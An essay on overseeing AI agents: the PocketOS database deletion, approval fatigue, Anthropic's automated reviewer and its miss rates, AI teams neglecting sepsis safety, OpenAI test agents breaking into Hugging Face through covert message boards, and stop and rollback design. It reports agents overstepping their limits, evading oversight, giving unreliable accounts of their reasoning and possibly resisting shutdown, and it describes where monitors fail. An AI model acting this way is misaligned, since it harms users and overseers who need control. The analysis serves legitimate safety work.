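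People choose whether to file confidential reports, so the number of reports does not show how often something happens. Someone who fears a penalty has more reason to file one than someone who noticed a confusing display but broke no rule. Confidential reports also do not help a household that lost its heat and needs someone to identify the mistake and pay for it.

The two systems can work together if one applies to the company and the other to its staff. The company should have to report every shutoff or trip, with penalties for leaving things out. Its staff should be able to describe their own mistakes to a body that can't punish them. California's regulator has a whistleblower website and a safety hotline, which brought in one submission and two inquiries in June 2026. But both go to the division that issues the penalties, so they are better suited to reporting an employer's misconduct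 than to admitting one's own confusion.

Penalties should also make it cheaper for a company to admit a failure than to hide it. If auditors find one in five hidden failures, a company that cares only about money will hide its failures unless the penalty for a hidden failure is more than five times the penalty for a reported one. San Diego Gas & Electric's penalty for the October 2023 shutoff was $11,090, which included the late warnings it had not reported.

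## How well are AI agents' actions checked today?

California's power companies have to explain each planned shutoff to a regulator. When an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, on 24 April 2026, the public explanations came from the company's founder and its cloud provider, who disagree about some of the causes.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem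 by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider, and that volume held the live database. The deletion required a token, a digital key that lets a program give Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. He says Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to pick. A token confined to the staging environment would have kept the agent out of the live database. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, not what it can do there, which supports Crane's complaint that he could not get one for domains alone.

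Several checks might have stopped the deletion. The agent had been given written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but such rules are only text that the model reads, and nothing enforced them. Cursor also advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. Crane doesn't say in his post whether Cursor was set to ask for his approval, so it is unclear whether that check failed or was switched off. By June, Cursor warned in its documentation, reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), that its automated reviewer "is not a security boundary" and could allow commands that a user would have blocked.

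The last possible check was at Railway. Someone who deleted the same volume on its website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway carried out commands from programs immediately.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. The answer is weak evidence of the cause because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, an agent's account of its reasoning can differ from what drove its actions.

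Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on Monday, according to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.

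Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X also blamed Crane, for trusting an agent with critical work. But he had given the agent a task in the test copy. He did not expect it to find the key it used to reach the live data, or expect that key to be so powerful.

Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion, including those that programs request (Railway, 2026). Previously, people had no time to stop one. Someone still has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours, but a missing database is hard to overlook.

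### What people approve

Many coding agents can ask for permission before running a command. If Cursor had asked Crane, he might have refused, but data from another coding agent suggest he might also have clicked "approve" without reading the command.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Most commands are harmless, so users could be right to approve nearly all of them. But people who answer the same question dozens of times a day may stop paying attention to it, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

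To measure how well people check AI agents' actions, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

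Anthropic compared them with *auto mode*, an AI reviewer that can replace the prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and did no worse in long sessions.

The testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a second check by someone as inattentive as the average tester would have added almost nothing.

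Under the rule for waiting, the one-minute review in the worked example was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught more than 27 percent of wrong actions. With a reviewer who catches 5 percent, waiting would not be worthwhile under most plausible assumptions.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent in auto mode can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo those changes later. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the reviewer first.

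The reviewer is a separate AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. It also doesn't see the files and web pages that the agent reads, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. But this means the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

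The check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at more length and can let the action through. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
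|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the needless blocks but lets through more actions that should have been blocked. That may be a sensible trade, since people who are often blocked needlessly tend to turn the protection off. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system feared that pilots would do this.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

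When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and hands the decisions back to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

In one of Anthropic's examples of what the reviewer should block, an agent hits a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, which closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. Auto mode's reviewer would therefore have had two chances to stop the PocketOS agent, at the search and at the deletion, though this doesn't prove that it would have saved the database.

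### How far to trust the 89 percent

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. A developer asked to approve deleting the company's live database has more reason to read the request. But the testers knew it was an evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual. Part of the drop from 17 to 5 percent may also be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth, so they make up a larger share of the testers at that point.

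Anthropic evaluated its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The head-to-head figures cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 89 percent therefore means little without the 0.4 percent from the separate test on ordinary actions.

Eleven percent of the dangerous commands got through, though Anthropic considered all of them clearly dangerous. Real cases may be harder. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. That figure also describes an earlier version of the reviewer. Since then, the AI safety company Apollo Research has attacked the reviewer with invented cases, and Anthropic responded by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Its miss rate on those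 attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, and part of the improvement appeared on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, but they chose which mode to use, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice, the riskiest work goes to manual approval, which would make it look worse than it is.

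In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried to hijack Claude models by planting instructions in material the models would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with the permission checks turned off. The reviewer therefore had almost nothing to catch, so the test is weak evidence of how well it works.

Even with these limits, ordinary clicking is unlikely to be the safer option, because the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large. But the study measured habitual approval, not careful review by someone who knows the system and has time. Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes makes sense only if people can still do that kind of careful review.

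### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests for single actions.

Rejection rates don't measure how well people detect danger, so the roughly thirteenfold higher rate for plans doesn't show that people check plans thirteen times as well. A user may reject a safe plan because it is too ambitious or uses the wrong method. And if 97 percent of single actions are harmless, rejecting 3 percent of them could be exactly right. The tester study measured how often people reject a single command that really is dangerous. Anthropic reports no such test for plans, which would require hiding a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people found it.

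The figures suggest that people are willing to disagree when they are asked once, at a natural pause, about something they have an opinion on. A developer reviewing a plan can use knowledge that the agent lacks, such as what the customer wants, whereas responding to a prompt to run one obscure command mostly takes patience.

Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* found that experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. At PocketOS, the agent chose to delete the volume only after it hit an unexpected error, so a plan approved beforehand would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Limits set before an agent acts have to cover departures from the plan, and something has to check the actions themselves.

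### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They extend Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they no longer use.

AI agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Newcomers who rely on these shortcuts from the start may never learn to recognise mistakes.

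The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use signs of user approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries without any developer intending it. Those summaries then make the next user less likely to look closely.

This position paper has stronger evidence for some steps of its argument than for others. Approval fatigue is well documented, and the testers' decline within a single session fits it. The loss of skill over months or years is a separate claim, because a break helps a tired person but doesn't restore forgotten knowledge of how a database works. The evidence for this loss comes mostly from studies of other kinds of automation, developers' own reports, and early research on people who write essays with AI. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but nobody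 has yet shown that it occurs in a deployed agent.

Some proposed remedies deliberately slow people down. A user might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important. Other remedies require less attention but use it better. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, while software checks anything that doesn't require judgment.

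Employers can also help by providing breaks, rotations, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They can drop output targets that reward fast approval, and make sure that the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. They can plant known errors to see whether the overseer finds them, much as Anthropic's study did, and give people who miss them a rest or more training. Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

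These proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper does not test them on people overseeing agents. Several would also be useless in an emergency. For example, a person with nine seconds left has no time to write down an independent opinion. Breaks, practice and planted errors are more promising because they happen before the emergency.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person also has to read the explanations, and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with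 an explanation.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to behave well. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences is a poor substitute for oversight if those people are no longer paying attention.

If software catches six times as many dangerous commands as people do, perhaps people should stop checking routine commands altogether. This partly fits the paper's recommendation to automate checks and save people's attention for real decisions. But the paper's main concern would still apply. Someone who has not looked at a command for weeks would suddenly be alerted that auto mode had blocked an agent three times in a row, and would have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

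### When several agents share the work

Companies increasingly assign several agents to one job. These agents could catch one another's mistakes, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team often checked less than an agent working alone.

In one experiment, AI agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model as the single agent.

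With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, and 5 points or less with two less capable ones. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent using the same model behaves, or from how a team did on a different task.

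The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous results. When they did find one, they were more likely to leave it alone because it was outside their assigned part. In the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The link between these behaviours and the gap was much weaker in the news task, where they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

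Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Teams did better when one agent was named safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. PG&E had nobody in that role at San Bruno. In the sepsis task, adding a safety lead raised the team's score by 26 points, or by 32 when the manager also wrote a safety specification. That combination was the most reliable across tasks.

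All the models in the study came from Anthropic, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the right one, which is debatable. Another AI model judged from the transcripts whether agents had ignored a problem. The researchers told it beforehand how each run had turned out, which created a risk of hindsight bias, but they reduced that risk by requiring a word-for-word quotation for every finding.

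### How long the 2026 intrusions ran

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that was not meant for messages. OpenAI did not begin shutting the tests down until 19 July, 68 days later. By then, the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for eight days.

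The agents were at least partly visible during that time. The table combines OpenAI's dates with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports the June alert.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet. | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn how significant this is. |
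| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board. | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop. |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. | Security staff close one route and rebuild the server, and testing resumes. |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials. | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | Investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face. | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face. |

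The automated monitoring worked at least twice. The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, leaving ample time to stop the test, but the people who received it misjudged what it meant. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003 when they discounted calls from their neighbours.

OpenAI had another chance after the July outage, when rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. But the staff in charge did not know how important it was and let testing restart. By 8 July, the agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

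OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on those products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

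## What should an AI agent be allowed to do before anyone can review it?

OpenAI's staff had weeks to notice what its test agents were doing, but nobody at PocketOS could have reviewed a deletion that took nine seconds. A person could have usefully intervened only beforehand, by deciding whether the agent should be able to delete a live database at all.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to decide what AI systems that build, test and defend software may do before review. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a class of actions the AI may take immediately and the limits on them. Each action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The AI may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it. People later check a sample of what the AI did.

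This is advance authorisation with an unusually strict rule for emergencies, because the AI will sometimes have to leave a real danger alone. Ghanem's reason for this rule is that reversibility "converts an error into a cost". A company can withstand many mistakes that it can undo, but may not withstand a single irreversible one.

Ghanem also considers how much harm a wrong action would do, how long a review takes compared with the time available, whether something independent can check the action, and whether an attacker could influence the information it is based on. For example, an AI system may block a suspicious internet address for a limited time, but only a person may change the envelope.

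The article is conceptual and reports no experiment. It predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample of limited, reversible ones will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one. The poor results of Anthropic's testers make this plausible, but nobody in that study checked samples afterwards.

### An agent defending a hospital

Suppose malware infects one laptop on a hospital's network at 2 a.m., and the number of infected machines doubles every three minutes. The security engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and work out what is happening. By then, the number has doubled five times and 32 machines are infected. An AI agent that watches the network could respond within seconds, and it has four possible actions.

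| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who is affected? | Cost of waiting 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, in a minute | Usually one user | Dozens more infected machines |
| Disable an account | Yes, in a minute | One user, or many machines if software uses the account | An intruder can keep using the account |
| Disconnect a ward's equipment | They can reconnect it, but may not be able to undo harm to a patient | Every patient on the ward | Malware may reach the equipment |
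| Erase a server | Only from a backup, over hours or days | Everyone who uses the server | Very little if staff disconnect it first |

Erasing the server is the most drastic action and the least urgent. An infected server can spread malware only while it is connected, so erasing it can wait once it is disconnected. Erasing it immediately would also destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. Ghanem would let an AI system act on its own to disconnect a working server only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it.

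The hospital ward is a harder case because a disconnected bedside monitor might keep measuring a patient's heartbeat but stop sending alarms to the nurses' station. Reconnecting it after two minutes does not help a patient whose heart stopped after one. Ghanem acknowledges that the framework is for software and that physical systems need separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible.

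The hospital might therefore set the following limits. The numbers are invented, and a real hospital would base them on drills and past incidents.

| Action | What the agent may do alone | Expiry | Review deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Up to 30 laptops, none on a protected list | The permission ends after an hour, but isolated laptops stay isolated | 15 minutes |
| Disable an account | Up to 5 accounts, none used by software or for emergency access | Access returns after 30 minutes unless a person extends the block | 15 minutes |
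| Disconnect a ward's equipment | Nothing. It alerts the engineer and the nurse in charge, who must both agree | An unused approval lapses after 5 minutes | Nurses check patients immediately, and managers review the decision the same day |
| Erase a server | Nothing. Staff make this decision without the agent | None needed | Before the erasure |

The expiry times work differently because the consequences differ if nobody acts before they run out. A laptop that reconnected automatically after an hour could restart the outbreak, so only the agent's permission to isolate more laptops expires. A doctor who can't open patients' records may be a greater danger than an intruder who briefly regains access, so the account reactivates automatically. Another hospital could reasonably keep accounts locked if they can reach a great deal of data. In either case, only a person can renew the agent's permission.

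If the hospital has 3,000 laptops, the cap of 30 means a false alarm can disconnect at most 1 percent of them before someone responds. But a real outbreak could reach 32 machines in the same 15 minutes, so the agent might hit the cap around the time the engineer logs in. A higher cap would let the agent isolate more infected laptops, but a false alarm could also disconnect more working ones. The hospital could allow more isolations when a second, independent sign confirms the attack.

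The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the alert about the ward. Under these limits, the equipment stays connected and may become infected. A better option might be to cut only the ward's connections to the internet and the office network, keeping the link between the monitors and the nurses' station. If engineers and nurses have tested this together before an attack and found that alarms still work, the hospital could let the agent do it immediately.

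### How undo works, and what it can't undo

To undo a change, a system needs a record of how things were before. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that automatically saves a copy of a file, setting or database record before an agent overwrites or deletes it. Databases have long used logs in a similar way to reverse failed transactions.

Undoing a task with several steps requires reversing its outside effects as well as restoring a saved copy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that returns to a saved checkpoint and then runs a compensating action, where one exists, for each outside change made since. If the hospital's agent disabled an account and ordered a replacement laptop, undoing the task would mean re-enabling the account and cancelling the order.

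*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes restoring an agent's memory and unwinding a half-finished task, as well as the rarest and most important kind of rollback, reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

An agent cannot undo some of its effects on the outside world. It might email 4,000 employees to say that an intruder has stolen patients' records, or send a suspicious file containing those records to an outside company for analysis. It could send a correction and ask the company to delete the file, but people would already have read the email and the data would already have left the hospital. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that keep learning, therefore lets the AI propose an irreversible action but has a separately governed component decide whether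 it happens.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five systems for running agents and found that resuming from even a correctly restored checkpoint can be unsafe because the outside world has changed since the checkpoint was saved. Suppose the hospital's agent saves a list of active accounts at 2 a.m. and an engineer restores it at 9 a.m. An employee dismissed at 8 a.m. would regain access.

### How limits on reach and speed work

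PocketOS's agent deleted the database even though it had been given written rules against destructive commands. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes limits that a separate program enforces, so they don't depend on the agent following them. Every request to use a tool, read data or contact another agent goes through this program, which can allow the request, block it, edit it (for example, by removing confidential details) or hold it for a person to review.

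The program follows a written specification of which tools each agent may use and how much each agent may do. In one example, the coordinating agent may make at most 25 tool calls, and the whole task may take at most 180 seconds and cost at most $1. The agents can't change these limits.

Luo and Leon-Garcia built a small prototype and ran it on three simulated tasks, one of which was responding to a disaster. In 25 runs of each task, they deliberately showed every agent tools it had no permission to use. The agents attempted 187 forbidden actions, and the program blocked all of them. This shows that the mechanism works, but it was not a security test, because nobody was attacking the program and a script approved every request that would have gone to a person.

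Limits like these can fail if they apply to each agent separately. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law deals with stopping dangerous systems, reports that 700 of OpenAI's test agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had been allowed ten actions, together they could have taken 7,000. The hospital's cap of 30 laptops must apply to the combined total for all the agents it runs, including any that other agents start.

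Checking one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. An agent's job may include both reading a patient database and sending messages, but doing one after the other could leak the records. A program can easily count laptops or check a list of permitted tools, but to judge whether a message reveals confidential information, it may need another AI model, which can be wrong.

### What if there is no safe state?

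In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) challenge reliance on emergency stops and rollbacks. An emergency stop needs a trigger that someone specified in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in situations nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one.

Stopping can also do harm. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. An agent's work may be spread across several models, cloud services and accounts, so stopping it in one place may leave it running in another.

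Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was usually a lack of technical means in incidents involving agents and a lack of legal authority in harms such as fraud and deepfakes. People probably stop AI systems more often than the 80 percent figure suggests, because an agent stopped early may do no harm and never appear in a database of incidents.

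These are good reasons not to give an agent broad powers and count on stopping it later. They are weaker objections to an action envelope, because the person who defines it can leave out any action that has no safe state. A trigger also doesn't have to describe the emergency. For example, the cap of 30 laptops stops the agent from isolating more, whatever the reason.

The objection still applies to the ward. Once malware has reached the monitors, it is dangerous either to leave them connected or to disconnect them. Even with a stop button, the hospital needs enough nurses to watch the patients in person.

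When people can stop an agent, they need to know what the stop did. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) looked at public accounts of trouble with coding agents. In some, stopping an agent returned it to the step where it had been stuck. In others, a scheduled task kept running after reaching its limit. The paper recommends showing which actions the agent completed, which ones the stop cancelled, and which ones the agent would repeat if someone pressed "continue". The hospital's engineer might see "22 laptops isolated, 3 requests cancelled" and know where to start.

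### Holding one action while the rest continue

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when one of an agent's actions needs human review, the system should hold that action and the steps that depend on it while independent steps continue. After the person responds, the system would recheck the dependent steps using current information.

At the hospital, the agent could keep isolating laptops while it waited for permission to disconnect the ward. If it had also planned to switch the ward to backup monitors, it would postpone that step. When the nurse and the engineer agreed four minutes later, the system would check whether the ward's equipment was still at risk before disconnecting anything.

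Luo and Leon-Garcia give a similar example from a disaster. Their agents recommend evacuating several city blocks, but the order waits for the incident commander, who approves it and adds another block. Meanwhile, the agents continue routine work such as sending standard equipment.

This prevents one slow approval from holding up everything else, so an organisation has less reason to drop the approval requirement. But the system has to recognise which steps are independent. For example, if the nurses were planning to use a laptop to watch their patients, isolating it makes disconnecting the ward more dangerous, even though the two steps may look unrelated. Neither paper tests how often a system would miss such a dependency.

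### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

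Gardhouse and colleagues note that this year's postponement of the Act's main high-risk requirements also covers Article 14, so these obligations start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

Many agents will not be covered even then. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, a safety component of one, or meant for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The hospital's security agent might not fit any of these descriptions.

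Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action by a covered agent. Nannini and colleagues interpret it as requiring whatever form of oversight the provider's risk assessment shows is needed. Reviewing an action afterwards can be enough if the remaining risk is acceptable. If an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they think the provider also needs a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt, an undo function or adjustable limits.

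This interpretation fits the hospital's limits fairly well. The agent could isolate a laptop without approval because staff can reconnect it, but it could not erase a server. The interpretation also implies that the agent should not be able to take actions that are both too dangerous to review only afterwards and too fast for anyone to interrupt. Courts have not tested it because the obligation does not yet apply.

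Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need, or when the system may start again. Perez also surveyed forty sets of AI rules and guidelines from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop or when to resume.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify another gap, between the duties of the company that provides a system and those of the organisation that uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures or describe them. The user must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but has no clear duty to put the provider's measures into practice. A hospital could therefore buy an agent with a good stop control without checking that the night staff know how to use it.

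### Should people keep the last word?

Researchers, companies and officials from several countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced guidance on managing agents. They recommended that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls the agent can't tamper with. The response can range from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. They also recognised that people can't approve every action, and recommended relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

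"At any point" is a demanding standard when an action takes less than a second. The engineer can stop the agent before it isolates the next laptop, but probably not while it is isolating the current one. For fast actions, the useful parts of this standard are being able to reverse the action and prevent more like it.

Microsoft puts more weight on how the model itself behaves. Its draft code of conduct would have models fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Under this code, the hospital's agent would stop at 30 laptops and call for help, even if isolating one more would probably contain the malware.

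That could do real harm in a severe outbreak. But if an agent may ignore its limits whenever it considers the emergency serious enough, the limits don't really constrain it, and an attacker would only have to convince it that there was such an emergency. If 30 is too low, the hospital should raise the cap after a drill, when people have time to consider the consequences.

The military argument goes further and questions the value of a human override. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. When they see one, they risk either letting a real attack through or killing civilians. Santoro argues that commanders should set the balance between these errors as a matter of policy when the system is designed. He thinks an operator under fire, who has no more information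 than the system and is less able to process it, can't reliably correct its individual decisions. The operator should instead watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks.

Critics might reply that combat is too unpredictable for decisions made in advance. Santoro answers that an unfamiliar situation is also hard for a frightened person with seconds to decide. That is a fair point, but the essay has no data comparing decisions made in advance with those made in the moment. The argument also assumes that the operator has no extra information, but a soldier who sees children getting out of the van knows something the system may not.

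The hospital could use both approaches. For laptops, Santoro's approach is better, because the engineer has little to add about each one but can notice that the agent has isolated 25 laptops in a department with no other sign of trouble. On the ward, the nurse in charge knows which patients can safely go without a monitor, so she should be able to refuse.

### Where the comparison with relays and officials fails

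A relay on the power grid can take only one action, while an agent chooses among many. In 25 ordinary runs of Luo and Leon-Garcia's disaster task, the agents followed 25 different sequences of actions. A short list of permitted actions, enforced from outside the agent, removes much of this difference. The hospital's agent is much easier to predict because it can take only two actions on its own.

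The list still lets the agent choose when and where to act. Isolating 30 laptops may be harmless if they are spread across the hospital, but would not be if they were all in the emergency department, so the hospital also needs a cap for each department. Even with these caps, somebody has to think of the dangerous combinations beforehand.

Past performance is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a switch. An audit of a switch's past trips helps predict next year's, provided the switch and conditions stay the same. But a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, and the old record then describes a different system. Ghanem recommends repeating certain tests after every replacement.

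The law lets officials choose among many actions partly because someone else can judge whether there was an emergency. An agent might both declare the emergency and pick the remedy, as the US Department of Energy does with its 90-day orders. The hospital can separate these powers by requiring an independent detector to confirm the attack before the agent gets a higher cap. Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly use a fixed program to check every change the coordinating agent proposes, so the agent can't expand its own permissions.

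A second AI model may be a poor independent check, because similar models can make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 attacks the agent declares are false alarms. In tests with false alarms that other people planted, the second model fails to recognise 10 percent. If the two models' errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 case out of 100:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But the second model might miss half of the false alarms that fooled the agent, since the same things mislead it. Both would then be wrong in 5 cases out of 100:

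0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted ones. A ratio of 1 would mean the errors are independent, and here the ratio is 0.50 / 0.10 = 5. Early studies of programs written by different AI models found that the programs failed the same tests much more often than they would if their errors were independent, but Ghanem has not measured the ratio for agents that defend networks. Until someone does, the hospital would be safer with a different kind of check, such as an alarm on a decoy file that nobody has a reason to open.

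Unlike a relay, an agent may also resist being stopped. Perez argues that a capable agent can work out how a stop works and act to defeat it. Nannini and colleagues add that training may have rewarded an agent for evading oversight, in which case telling it not to isn't enough. The practical answer is to stop the agent from outside, for example by cancelling its credentials and blocking its network connection. An official who defies a court can be punished, but punishing an agent makes little sense, so a named person has to answer for the limits it was given. Santoro would also hold designers, buyers and commanders responsible, and treat an honest mistake differently from ignoring a known fault.

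These safeguards deal least well with the possibility that an attacker is faking the emergency. Spilled solvent can fool a gas sensor, but it doesn't adapt when the gas company changes the settings, as an attacker can. An intruder could plant signs of infection on healthy laptops so that the hospital's agent disconnects them. Ghanem would give an AI system less freedom when attackers can influence the information it receives, which they nearly always can in network defence.

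The cap and the protected list limit the damage from such a trick without preventing it. An intruder who knew about the cap could also fake 30 infections to use it up, then release real malware while the agent waited for the engineer. A higher cap would help against the real malware but let a fake outbreak disconnect more laptops. Requiring a second sign of attack makes both tricks harder, unless the intruder can fake that too. The intruder could also alter the records people need to review the decision, so the hospital should keep copies where neither the agent nor an infected machine can change them.
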